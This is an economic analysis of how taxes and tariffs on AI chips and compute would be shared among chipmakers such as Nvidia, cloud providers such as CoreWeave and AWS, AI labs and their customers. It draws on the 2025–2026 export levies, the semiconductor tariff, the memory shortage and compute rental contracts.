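The analysis so far assumes that chipmakers already charge as much as buyers will pay. But buyers have often had to wait for chips, which suggests that some would pay more. In Nvidia's November 2025 earnings release, co-founder Jensen Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) His statement is weak evidence because he was talking about rented chips rather than new ones, and he had an obvious reason to advertise strong demand.

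Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion, but its gross margin rose only from 73.4% to 74.8%. Memory makers' margins rose much faster as their products grew scarce. A company that sets its prices as a multiple of its costs and lets customers queue would have a steady margin like Nvidia's. This isn't proof that Nvidia prices this way, because its output also grew very quickly, and the shortage of its chips may not have worsened over the year.

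Nvidia also says that its pricing "generally does not fluctuate with short-term changes in our costs". That suggests it would absorb a charge it expected to last a few months. But it could soon pass on a permanent tax, because it introduces a new chip architecture every year and has to set a price for each new product. If the next generation cost $46,000 per chip, customers would have trouble telling how much of the increase was due to better performance rather than the tax.

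List prices could also overstate how much of the tax customers bear. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds. The companies included AI developers that buy its chips directly or through cloud providers. Nvidia also guaranteed $3.5 billion of obligations for young companies' land, power and buildings. It could pass on the whole tax in its prices but return part of the money to some customers through cheaper financing. Customers that got no such help would bear the whole tax.

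Over several years, chipmakers can respond to a tax by building less capacity. The formula from the previous section gave a pass-through rate of 13% when supply could barely adjust and 79% when companies had time to cancel projects. The second figure may be too high for chips, because chipmakers might cancel few factories over a tax that still left them with very good returns. TSMC earns a gross margin of about two-thirds and still can't meet demand, which suggests that something other than the price is holding back construction, such as the time it takes to install equipment or a fear that the AI boom will end.

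### Chips that Nvidia doesn't sell

Nvidia would also have to consider that some of its customers can design their own chips. Google develops its AI processors, TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon has its Trainium line. Anthropic uses both as well as Nvidia's chips, so at least one of the largest AI labs can shift some work among them when relative prices change.

Custom chips limit how much Nvidia can raise its prices in response to a tax only if the tax on them is lower. If every AI chip owes the same fixed sum, the gap between Nvidia's price and the cost of an alternative doesn't change. A tax on the sale price widens the gap. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and Broadcom supplies Google with one that does the same work for $20,000. If both sellers pass on a 10% tax, Nvidia's chip goes up by $4,000 and Google's by $2,000. Nvidia would have to absorb $2,000 to keep the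 gap at $20,000.

The threat from custom chips develops slowly, because designing a chip takes years and customers have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia's hardware. Custom chips also need TSMC's production lines, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. When those are scarce, Google can get more chips only by outbidding other buyers for the inputs, so the total amount of compute may hardly change.

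Few of Nvidia's customers other than the hyperscalers could develop their own chips. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-center products in the latest quarter. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, and sales to that group nearly tripled in a year. Nvidia might therefore offer hyperscalers discounts to offset a tax and pass the full tax on to everyone else, which would hurt independent cloud providers and the labs that rent from them.

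### A 15% share of H20 sales

The US government has twice tried to take a percentage of Nvidia's sales to China. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, a reduced-performance chip the company had designed for the Chinese market, in return for 15% of the revenue. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Raise H20 Prices to Shield Profits* (2025) cites a report that Nvidia was preparing to raise the H20's price by up to 18% so that Chinese customers would cover the charge.

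That number is almost exactly what Nvidia would need to recover the full tax. Nvidia would keep 85% of whatever it charged, so to end up with $100 it would have to charge $100 ÷ 0.85, or $117.65, an increase of 17.6%. At $118, the government would get $17.70 and Nvidia would keep $100.30.

The same article cites an analyst who expected the price rise to reduce Nvidia's gross margin on the H20 from 71% to 60%. Nvidia would not be absorbing the charge, however, because its profit per chip would rise slightly. At the old price of $100, Nvidia paid its suppliers $29 and earned $71. At $118, it would pay the government $17.70 and its suppliers $29, and earn $71.30, which is 60% of the higher price.

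A fall in gross margin alone doesn't show that a chipmaker absorbed a cost increase, because the margin also falls when it passes the full increase on to buyers. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027. Starting from a 75% margin, it would report about 71.5% if its costs rose by $3.50 for every $100 of sales and it absorbed the whole increase, or if its costs rose by $4.90 and it passed the whole increase on.

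Raising the price enough to recover the full 15% charge on each chip isn't necessarily the most profitable choice, since a higher price loses customers. If Nvidia was already charging the most profitable price for H20s, and demand had the same elasticity at every price, it would do best by raising the price the full 17.6% and selling about 20% fewer chips. With linear demand, it would raise the price by only 2.6%. For some of the chips, the best increase was probably close to zero, because Nvidia had already taken a $4.5 billion accounting loss on unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments after the government restricted exports in April 2025. Once the cost of making a chip is already lost, the most profitable price is the one that brings in the most revenue, whether the seller keeps 100% of that revenue or 85%.

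Nvidia made hardly any sales that could have tested these predictions. It reported about $60 million of H20 revenue under the August licenses, out of total revenue of $215.9 billion for the year. The government's share would have been $9 million. The H20 revenue was reported without the number of chips sold, so we can't use it to tell whether the price went up.

Chinese authorities were investigating whether Nvidia's chips contained security backdoors, and the country's internet regulator had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to justify their H20 purchases. The companies might have bought just as few at the old price, so the low sales also don't show that Chinese buyers refused to pay more.

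### How a cut of H200 sales became an import duty

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much better chip, the H200, and this time the government wanted 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration arranged to collect the money when the chips entered the United States.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new rules require Nvidia to send chips bound for China to the United States first, so that an independent laboratory can test them. TrendForce's *Trump Targets NVIDIA H200, AMD MI325X with 25% Tariff* (2026) explains that the chips are then subject to a 25% tariff, which Trump imposed on January 14, 2026, a day after the Commerce Department relaxed its licensing rules for the H200. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president act against imports that threaten national security.

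Customs authorities often refund most of the duty on goods that an importer re-exports, a practice called drawback. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* notes that no drawback is available for this tariff, so the government keeps the money when the chips leave for China. In a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published in November, Senator Wyden and Representative Richard Neal call the arrangement "what appears to be an unconstitutional export tax system".

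A 25% duty can cost less than a 25% share of sales because the two percentages may apply to different amounts. US customs law normally bases the duty on the price paid when the goods were sold for export to the United States, excluding the duty itself. For an H200, that price could be close to what the Chinese customer pays, or it could be the much lower price that Nvidia pays its manufacturer. The table shows the difference for a hypothetical chip that costs Nvidia $10,000 and sells for $30,000.

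| Levy | Charge if the sale price stays at $30,000 | Price that would restore Nvidia's profit per chip | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of sales revenue | $4,500 | $35,294 | 17.6% |
| 25% of sales revenue | $7,500 | $40,000 | 33.3% |
| 25% duty on a customs value of $30,000 | $7,500 | $37,500 | 25% |
| 25% duty on a customs value of $10,000 | $2,500 | $32,500 | 8.3% |

In the last row, the duty stays at $2,500 whatever Nvidia charges its customer, so it works like a fixed tax per chip even though it is legally a percentage. A company that owed it would have a strong reason to keep the import price low and earn its profit on a later sale.

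The H20 had few buyers outside China, which gave Nvidia a reason to accept less for it. The H200 sells all over the world, so Nvidia can refuse Chinese offers that would earn it less than American ones, and Chinese buyers would probably bear most of the duty. But the Commerce Department limits shipments to China to 50% of the volume sold in the United States. If Chinese companies wanted more chips than that, the limit would already have pushed the price up to the most they would pay, so the duty would come out of Nvidia's profit.

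The evidence here is also limited. When Nvidia published its annual report in February, it had a license to sell small amounts, had earned nothing from H200 sales under the program and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. Wyden and Neal write that the Commerce Department has since approved sales to Chinese companies, but approval doesn't show that any chips were delivered. Nvidia's November forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data-center computing products in China.

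### The exemption for American data centers

The January tariff exempts most of the chips that Americans buy. Without that exemption, it could have been the world's first large tax on AI chips. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, a White House fact sheet published on the day of the proclamation, names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of covered chips and describes an exemption for chips that support "the buildout of the U.S. technology supply chain".

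According to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, the tariff applies only to logic chips within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, and to certain machines and parts that contain them. It exempts seven uses: data centers, repairs, research, startups, the public sector, consumer electronics and civilian industry.

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no duty paid. A 25% duty on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion. Nvidia earned a gross profit of about $133 billion in the six months to July 26, according to its press release and *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). It could have paid the entire bill, including the part due on other companies' products, and kept almost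 three-quarters of its gross profit.

The data-center exemption covers only facilities above 100 megawatts, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). The trade group wants Congress and the administration to protect smaller sites too. The current rule is the opposite of what someone trying to slow the largest training runs would want, because a company equipping a giant data center for such a run owes nothing, while a small operator may owe 25% unless it qualifies for another exemption.

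The administration has been considering a broader second phase. The proclamation allowed wider tariffs on chips and products containing them, along with relief for companies that invest in American manufacturing. A Commerce Department report that would help decide the exemption's future was due on July 1, but the department hadn't published it by August. That month, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a report that the exemption might disappear. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). CCIA described the exemption as still under review in late October, and the administration had announced no second-phase tariff by early December.

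Lutnick's condition could matter more than the tariff rate. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors and is building factories in Arizona. If those factories earned it an exemption for the chips it makes in Taiwan, the tariff would have little effect on AI. Otherwise, the effect would depend on whether the government taxed chips or finished servers. A duty on a server also applies to its memory, its casing and Nvidia's profit on the processors inside. An importer could reduce the bill by importing the parts at lower declared values and assembling the server in the United States.

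CCIA argues that a tariff on servers would feed a price spiral, and points to imports from Mexico, where many AI servers are assembled. The number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose to about three and a half times its 2019 level. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell another 24% from a year earlier and the total value more than doubled. These figures don't show that the same server became that much more expensive, because Nvidia has moved from selling boards with a few processors to complete systems with dozens, and a single unit in the customs data may now contain far more compute.

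### Who paid the tariffs of 2025?

There is little evidence from AI chips, but tariffs on other goods offer a comparison. Economists usually estimate how much of a tariff foreign sellers absorb by measuring how far the price before duty falls after the tariff is imposed. *Tariff Pass-Through at the Border and at the Store* (Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) found that this price barely fell after the US tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019, so American importers bore nearly all of the cost.

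The tariffs of 2025 had similar effects at the border. *The Incidence of Tariffs* (Gopinath and Neiman, 2025) estimates that close to 100% of the tariffs passed through to American import prices. *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) found that American companies and consumers bore 94% of the cost in the first eight months of 2025 and 86% by November, as foreign sellers absorbed a little more.

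Shop prices rose much less. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez tracked them daily in *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs* (2025) and found that they had risen by roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tariff rate within several months. Part of the gap arises because the import price is only a fraction of the shop price. Importers and retailers also accepted lower profits, at least for a while.

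Who bears a tax on AI chips depends largely on how American chipmakers and their American customers divide it. The border results don't show this, because they only measure how the burden is divided between countries. Nvidia, for example, is an American company that buys from Taiwan. Suppose it imports a processor for $10,000, pays a $2,500 duty, and still charges its customers $40,000. Because TSMC's price hasn't changed, a study of import prices would correctly find that Americans bore 100% of the tariff, but it wouldn't show that Nvidia had absorbed the whole amount without passing any of it on to its customers.

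Most of the goods in these studies also come from industries with many sellers, thin margins and customers in many countries. A Vietnamese furniture maker that earns 5% on its sales can't absorb a 20% tariff, and it can sell its tables in Europe instead. Nvidia has enough profit to absorb such a tariff several times over. It would also find it harder to replace its American sales, since American companies buy so many of the world's AI chips that sending a large share of them elsewhere would push down prices abroad. These differences suggest that Nvidia would absorb more of a US tariff than the typical exporter did, though probably less than it would absorb of a worldwide tax at the same rate.

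Steel may be a closer comparison, because steelmakers have expensive plants that they don't want to leave idle. Amiti, Redding and Weinstein, in *Who's Paying for the US Tariffs?* (2020), found that after about a year, foreign steelmakers had cut their prices enough to absorb roughly half of the tariff. But the world had too much steel at the time, so steelmakers were competing for customers. Chipmakers have much less reason to cut their prices, because buyers have been competing for a limited supply of AI chips.

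## Would cloud providers pass the tax on to AI labs?

Cloud providers faced something like a chip tax in 2026, when memory became far more expensive. This raised the cost of new AI servers but not the cost of running existing ones. Rents for AI chips rose by almost 40% within months, but much of the increase seems to have come from a surge in demand, which a tax would not bring. The increase is therefore not good evidence that clouds would pass nearly all of a tax on to AI labs.

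Cloud providers would probably bear most of a tax on rented chip-hours at first, unless their contracts let them bill it to the lab. Labs would pay a larger share over several years.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The price of DRAM, the working memory in servers, phones and laptops, had been rising for several quarters before it began to climb sharply in January. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges rentals of AI chips, put contract prices for two common types of DRAM at about four and five times their level a year earlier. According to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), contract prices then rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and will likely rise another 20% in the fourth. Together, those three increases would triple the price. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) forecasts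 a smaller fourth-quarter rise of 10% to 15%.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by 98% and then another 50%. For every $100 they invested in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory in 2026 and $202 in 2027. Spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall from $105 in 2026 to $95 in 2027.

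Amazon raised some of its prices twice during the shortage. Its cloud business, AWS, sells "Capacity Blocks", which let customers reserve AI chips for a day to several weeks, often for a training run. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that in January the hourly rate for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips rose 15%, from $34.61 to $39.80. A second increase of about 20% in July brought the hourly rate to $5.97 per chip, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon quietly raises price tag on EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML*. Together, the two increases raised the rate by 38%.

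Most chips are rented under longer contracts, whose prices are usually private. SemiAnalysis estimates them by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers. It found that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, the H200's predecessor, rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

### How much of the rise was cost?

More expensive memory was a big enough shock to explain the whole increase. Suppose the clouds paid three times as much for memory in 2026 as in 2025. A project that cost $100 million in 2026, with $47 million of that going on memory, would have cost about $69 million at the earlier prices. Memory alone would then have made it 46% more expensive to build. (The effect on an AI server was probably smaller, because its processors cost so much.)

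But costs don't directly set the rent on a chip already running, and several facts suggest that demand drove the increase. The venture investor Tunguz reports that short-term rents for Nvidia's newer B200 chip rose 114% in six weeks, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95, with jumps around the release of major AI models. An 80% rise in memory prices couldn't account for that increase even if servers contained nothing but memory.

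Amazon's July price increase doesn't fit a pure cost explanation either. The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites* cites a report that Amazon did not raise prices for its own Trainium chips, which also use high-bandwidth memory. Amazon attributed both increases to supply and demand. Businesses usually prefer to blame their suppliers when they raise prices, so Amazon's explanation is at least weak evidence that it charged more because demand allowed it to.

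The January increase is harder to interpret. InfoQ's *AWS Hikes EC2 Capacity Block Rates by 15%* reports that it covered Trainium and older Nvidia hardware as well as the latest chips, and quotes the cloud economist Corey Quinn calling it "a policy decision". Amazon had paid for the memory in those older machines long before the increase. But a shortage of new servers makes old ones more valuable whether cost or demand caused the shortage, so the higher price of old chips doesn't show which was responsible.

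By late November, rents were falling while costs rose. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in a quarter when memory contracts were still getting more expensive. If rents had simply followed costs, they should have kept rising.

Higher costs probably caused some of the earlier rise, though indirectly. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had gone up, and that some cloud operators then delayed or abandoned projects. Fewer chips reached the market, so clouds could charge higher rents for those that did. A tax on new chips would raise rents for AI labs in the same way, but not immediately. The 38% increase is a poor estimate of how much of a tax clouds would pass on, because it also includes the effect of new demand.

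### Old chips and new chips

A tax on chip purchases doesn't apply to chips that companies already own, but it can still raise the rent on them. Suppose a new chip does twice as much work as an old one. The new chip costs $4.00 an hour over its life, including its purchase price, running costs and a normal return for investors. Providers keep adding chips until the rent on a new one falls to $4.00 an hour, so the old chip rents for $2.00. The old chip costs 50 cents an hour to run, which leaves its owner $1.50.

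Now the government taxes new chips at a rate that comes to 40 cents per hour of the chip's life. If chipmakers don't cut their prices, providers buy fewer chips until the rent on a new one reaches $4.40 an hour. Labs will then pay $2.20 an hour for an old chip, since it does half the work of a new one. The old chip's owner owes no tax and keeps the extra 20 cents an hour.

Suppose instead that the government taxes each hour a chip runs, at 40 cents for a new chip and 20 cents for an old one. At first, the number of chips is fixed, and labs will rent all of them only if the total hourly price, including the tax, stays at $4.00 for a new chip and $2.00 for an old one, so the owners pay the whole tax. Over the next few years, the owners build less capacity, the total price rises by 10%, and the labs end up paying the tax.

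| Per hour | Before any tax | Purchase tax, after rents adjust | Hourly tax, at first | Hourly tax, after rents adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab pays for a new chip | $4.00 | $4.40 | $4.00 | $4.40 |
| Lab pays for an old chip | $2.00 | $2.20 | $2.00 | $2.20 |
| Owner of the old chip keeps | $1.50 | $1.70 | $1.30 | $1.50 |
| Government collects on one of each | $0 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

A lab that rents one old chip and one new chip eventually pays 60 cents more an hour under either tax. The government gets all of that money under the hourly tax, but a third of it goes to the owner of the old chip under the purchase tax.

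Owners of H100s have already had a gain like this. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, although before late 2025 most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall sharply as newer chips arrived. A provider with 10,000 H100s whose rate rose from $1.70 to $2.35 per chip-hour would take in another $57 million a year from the same hardware.

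Companies that already own the most chips, such as Google and Meta, would gain the most from a purchase tax, at least until those chips wore out. If chipmakers absorbed the tax, though, new chips would cost providers no more than before, so existing chips would not rise in value. Announcing the tax early would also start a rush to buy. SemiAnalysis describes cloud providers hurrying to secure hardware before the next price increase in early 2026, a rush that made the shortage worse.

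In the example, an old chip owes half as much hourly tax as a new one. A flat charge of 40 cents on any chip would hurt owners of old chips more. Even after rents had adjusted, the owner of the old chip would keep $1.30 an hour instead of $1.50. An even older chip that rented for 80 cents before the tax would no longer be worth running.

### What the contracts say about new taxes

AI labs get much of their compute through contracts that last four or five years. SemiAnalysis says a single deal often covers 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These contracts secure the lab's supply and let the provider show lenders a steady income. If the government introduces a tax partway through a contract, the contract's terms determine who pays it first.

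CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, which CoreWeave disclosed in a securities filing, makes Meta responsible for any duties or taxes "relating to Customer's purchase of any Services", except taxes on CoreWeave's net income. CoreWeave's prices don't include the taxes Meta is responsible for, and CoreWeave can add them to Meta's invoice.

This may not fully protect CoreWeave, because a compute tax may not count as a tax on Meta's purchase. The table gives a plausible reading for several kinds of tax, though a separate order form or a court ruling could change the result.

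| Tax | Who would probably pay first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax on rented chip-hours | Meta | CoreWeave can add it to the invoice |
| Tax on CoreWeave's gross receipts | Unclear | It isn't a tax on net income, but Meta could argue that it falls on CoreWeave's business and not on Meta's purchase |
| Electricity tax or chip tariff | CoreWeave | The charge relates to what CoreWeave buys |
| Tax that the customer must withhold from the rent | CoreWeave | The contract treats whatever is left as full payment |

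Two taxes that raised the same amount from the same rental could fall on different companies at first, depending on how Congress worded them. If the tax were small enough, neither the cloud provider nor the lab would have much reason to argue over who pays it. For example, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so Virginia's electricity tax comes to about 1.5 cents an hour, less than 1% of the $2.35 hourly rent.

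CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI requires CoreWeave to provide all the equipment and hardware for the service. Unless another term moves the cost to OpenAI, CoreWeave would have to pay a tax on any chips it had promised but not yet bought. It would also need OpenAI's consent to substitute cheaper, lesser chips, because that would change the technical specifications. But if OpenAI asks for additional features, the agreement sets the extra fee at cost plus a margin. The tax on any hardware for those features would presumably count as a cost, so OpenAI would pay the tax and a markup on it.

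In some memory contracts, buyers and sellers share the risk of price changes. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that long-term agreements with price bands kept some sellers' server-memory prices from rising as fast as the market. A cloud contract could treat taxes similarly, with the provider absorbing increases up to an agreed limit and the lab paying the rest.

Labs can't easily leave a contract to avoid a tax. If CoreWeave ended its agreement with Meta because Meta had broken it, Meta would owe the fees for the rest of the term, minus whatever CoreWeave earned by selling the servers or moving them to another customer.

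Customers without a long contract have less protection. The Meta agreement lets CoreWeave change its on-demand rates at any time. AWS sets the price of a Capacity Block when the customer books it, which protects the customer from later increases, but only for weeks. A negotiated discount doesn't help much, because it is normally a percentage of the list price. Companies with such discounts still paid 15% more in January.

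### When the contract ends

The tax can shift from the lab to the cloud provider when their contract is renewed. Suppose a lab rents H100s for $2.35 an hour under a contract that makes it responsible for new taxes, and the government introduces a 10% tax on rents. The lab pays about $2.59 an hour until the contract ends. If the supply of chips hasn't changed by then, and labs will rent all of them only if the total price is $2.35, the provider has to accept about $2.14 before tax and so bears the entire tax.

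If a provider's contract doesn't let it bill the lab for the tax, the provider pays it at first. But if providers have built less capacity by the time the contract ends, the lab will have to pay more to renew.

The wait could be several years or a few months. OpenAI's first contract with CoreWeave, worth up to $11.9 billion, runs through October 2030, according to a CoreWeave filing quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*. Later agreements brought the total to as much as $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025). By contrast, SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic and Google under deals that can be ended on 90 days' notice after an initial period (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*). The same tax could therefore raise Anthropic's rent from SpaceX years before it affected OpenAI's rent from CoreWeave.

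Cape Fear Advisors also compares how much providers earn per megawatt each year on contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave gets about $40 million on deals of three to six months, and IREN, another provider, gets more than $20 million on recent three-year contracts. Five-year contracts bring in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million, though the companies don't all count megawatts in the same way.

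These differences affect how much tax a provider could absorb. Spread over five years, the cost of building a megawatt is $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year. At the lower cost, a provider with the $9.7 million contract would have $1.1 million left for electricity, staff and interest, and a 10% tax on its receipts would take nearly all of that. It might still profit if the hardware stayed useful after the contract ended. A provider that charges $40 million could pay $4 million in tax and still have far more left than its annual construction cost.

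Many labs' rents will change more when their contracts renew than they would under any tax now being discussed. If a lab's rent doubled after a tax took effect, someone who looked only at invoices might blame the tax, even if the main cause was the end of a cheap contract. If November's surplus of servers lasts, rents could just as easily fall after a tax, and providers would seem to have absorbed more of it than they had.

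### Labs that own their data centers

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, train AI models in their own data centers. When one of Google's research teams uses a Google chip, Google has no outside customer to bill. A tax on Google's electricity or chip purchases raises the whole company's costs, and its shareholders bear whatever part of the tax it can't recover from users, advertisers or suppliers.

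When Google trains on its own chip, it gives up the rent it could have charged someone else. If the market rent is $2.35 an hour, each hour of training costs Google $2.35, whatever its internal accounts show. If a purchase tax raises the market rent to $2.59, that hour costs Google $2.59, even on a chip it bought before the tax. The higher rent doesn't make Google as a whole poorer, because it also makes the chip more valuable. But it gives Google more reason to rent the chip out, and Google's researchers may find it harder to get time on it.

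A tax that covered only rented chips would push Google the other way. If outside customers still paid a total of $2.35, Google would keep only $2.14 after a 10% tax. It would do better to use the chip itself for any work worth more than that, while an independent lab that needed the same chip would still have to pay $2.35. (Wyden's plan tries to close this gap by assigning receipts to data centers that serve their owners.)

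These calculations assume that managers treat chips as if they could rent them out at any time. But many companies divide up computing time by quota, and a company that thinks it is in a race to build the best model may refuse to sell capacity to a rival at any price. SpaceX does rent to a rival, Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors cites an estimate from HSBC that SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google bring in $22 million to $50 million a year per megawatt, which gives some idea of what SpaceX gives up when it uses similar capacity to train xAI's models.

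Some AI companies that own data centers also rent compute. Meta rents from CoreWeave and Google rents from SpaceX, so a tax on rented chips would reach some of their compute too. If renting becomes more expensive, they can move work to their own data centers, at least until those are full, while a lab with no data centers doesn't have that option.

### Amazon's cash and CoreWeave's debt

Amazon plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). Although it could pay a sizable compute tax out of its other businesses for years, a profitable retail business is no reason to rent out chips for less than customers will pay.

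Amazon's size lets it keep promises that a smaller company might have to break. AWS told ITPro that it remains committed to not raising its fixed prices, such as those for On Demand rental, where customers pay by use without reserving in advance. Yet InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that customers have had trouble getting On Demand capacity even for ordinary servers. So Amazon, like Nvidia, may be charging less than the shortage would allow, in which case it could add a tax to the posted price and still rent out all its capacity.

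CoreWeave and similar companies borrow heavily to buy chips. SemiAnalysis explains in another article that these companies' lenders want a customer with a strong credit rating, or a hyperscaler's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. One CoreWeave credit agreement, posted by Boardroom Alpha, names the OpenAI contract in its definitions. If CoreWeave couldn't bill the tax to its customers, it would have less money for loan payments, and its lenders could share the loss.

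Debt would affect what CoreWeave could build next, but it wouldn't allow CoreWeave to charge more than Amazon for the same chip. A bank that expected a compute tax would probably refuse to finance a new data center unless the customer agreed to pay the tax or accepted a higher rent. If no lab agreed, CoreWeave wouldn't build it. Large clouds can fund projects themselves and accept lower returns for a while, so a tax might shift some construction to them from smaller companies.

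According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers commonly rent capacity from a smaller provider and resell it to an AI lab, which lets the provider borrow on the hyperscaler's credit. Each of the two contracts then needs its own tax clause. If Microsoft, for example, had agreed to cover new taxes for a provider but had promised a lab a fixed price, it would have to pay the tax itself until one of the contracts ended.

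Nvidia has taken on part of the risk too. Through April 2032, it must pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers, under an agreement that Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* values at $6.3 billion. If a tax drove some of those customers away, Nvidia could have to pay for the unused capacity.

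## Would AI labs charge their customers more?

AI labs would probably raise their prices after a tax on inference, but a tax on training gives a profit-seeking lab no immediate reason to do so. Every customer request adds to a lab's inference costs. A lab pays for a training run once, before it sells anything, and its later prices don't change that cost. Over several years, a training tax could also hurt customers, because labs might train weaker models, release them later or leave the market.

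### The most profitable price

Suppose a lab has spent $1 billion training a model and needs $2 of compute to produce each million tokens. At $10 per million tokens nobody buys, and each dollar off the price sells another 100 million batches of a million tokens. (This is the earlier monopolist example, scaled up.) A 20% tax on training compute would cost the lab $200 million, while a 20% tax on inference compute would raise the cost of each million tokens from $2.00 to $2.40.

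| Price per million tokens | Profit with no tax | Profit with the training tax | Profit with the inference tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.80 | $596 million | $396 million | $428 million |
| $6.00 | $600 million | $400 million | $440 million |
| $6.20 | $596 million | $396 million | $444 million |
| $6.40 | $584 million | $384 million | $440 million |

The training tax reduces the lab's profit by $200 million at every price, so $6.00 is still the most profitable price. Charging more to recover the money would reduce profit further, so the $200 million comes out of shareholders' returns. Under the inference tax, the most profitable price rises to $6.20, and customers pay half of the extra 40 cents in cost.

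Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, set out the same problem in general form. Training a model takes about 6 × n × d operations, where n is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and d is the number of tokens in the training data. The finished model needs about 2 × n operations for each token it handles. If a dollar buys E operations and the most anyone would pay for a token is V, their equations imply that the lab's best price is:

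**price = (V + 2n/E) ÷ 2**

Labs would pass on to their customers half of any increase in the cost of inference, 2n/E, but none of an increase in the cost of training, 6nd/E, because the training cost does not appear in the price formula.

Fine-tuning is an exception. Law firms and other businesses pay labs to train an existing model further on their documents, and Qian and colleagues note that the fee usually depends on the amount of data. This is training, but the lab repeats it for each order, so a tax on it would affect the price the same way as a tax on inference.

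The argument also assumes that the lab already charges the most profitable price. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets AI companies' pricing, and the rapid fall in their prices, as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. A lab that had held its price below $6.00 to win customers would have room to raise it, and a training tax that used up its cash might make it do so sooner. A lab without enough chips to serve everyone might absorb even an inference tax at first, as a chipmaker at full capacity would.

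### Weaker models and fewer labs

A lab that has not started a training run can decide against it. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a supplier that trains an AI model only if its expected profit on all the usage it will sell, before training costs, at least covers the cost of training. The lab in the example earns $1.6 billion from a model before training costs, so it would go ahead with a $1.4 billion run, but not if a 20% tax raised the cost to $1.68 billion. Its customers would then have to keep using the old model, perhaps until chips got cheaper.

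If enough labs made that choice, prices could rise because customers would have fewer labs to choose from. Suppose customers will spend $36 billion on a generation of models whatever the price, and three identical labs compete for that money by choosing how much to sell. In the standard model of this kind of competition, they charge one and a half times the cost of inference and earn $4 billion each before training costs. If training costs $3.5 billion, all three make a profit. A 20% tax raises the training cost to $4.2 billion, so one lab drops out and the remaining two charge twice the cost of inference, a third more than before. A 10% tax would have raised the training cost to only $3.85 billion, so no lab would have left and the price would not have changed.

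*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reaches a similar result for AI suppliers in general. A fixed cost that every supplier shares does not affect their choices unless it is large enough to change which suppliers take part, but a fixed cost that only some suppliers pay can affect competition. An American training tax would be the second kind of cost, since Chinese labs would not owe it.

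The three-lab example treats a training run as an entry fee that is the same for every company. In his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton distinguished entry fees from fixed costs that companies choose to incur, such as advertising and research, to make customers willing to pay more. If the fixed cost is only an entry fee, more companies enter as the market grows. But if companies can spend more to improve quality, existing companies do so as the market grows, newcomers have to match them, and a few companies stay dominant.

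AI looks more like the industries where companies spend to improve quality. Training costs have risen sharply along with sales, and the market is still concentrated. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the four largest companies' combined share fell only from about 95% to 81% in the three years to early 2026, although OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%.

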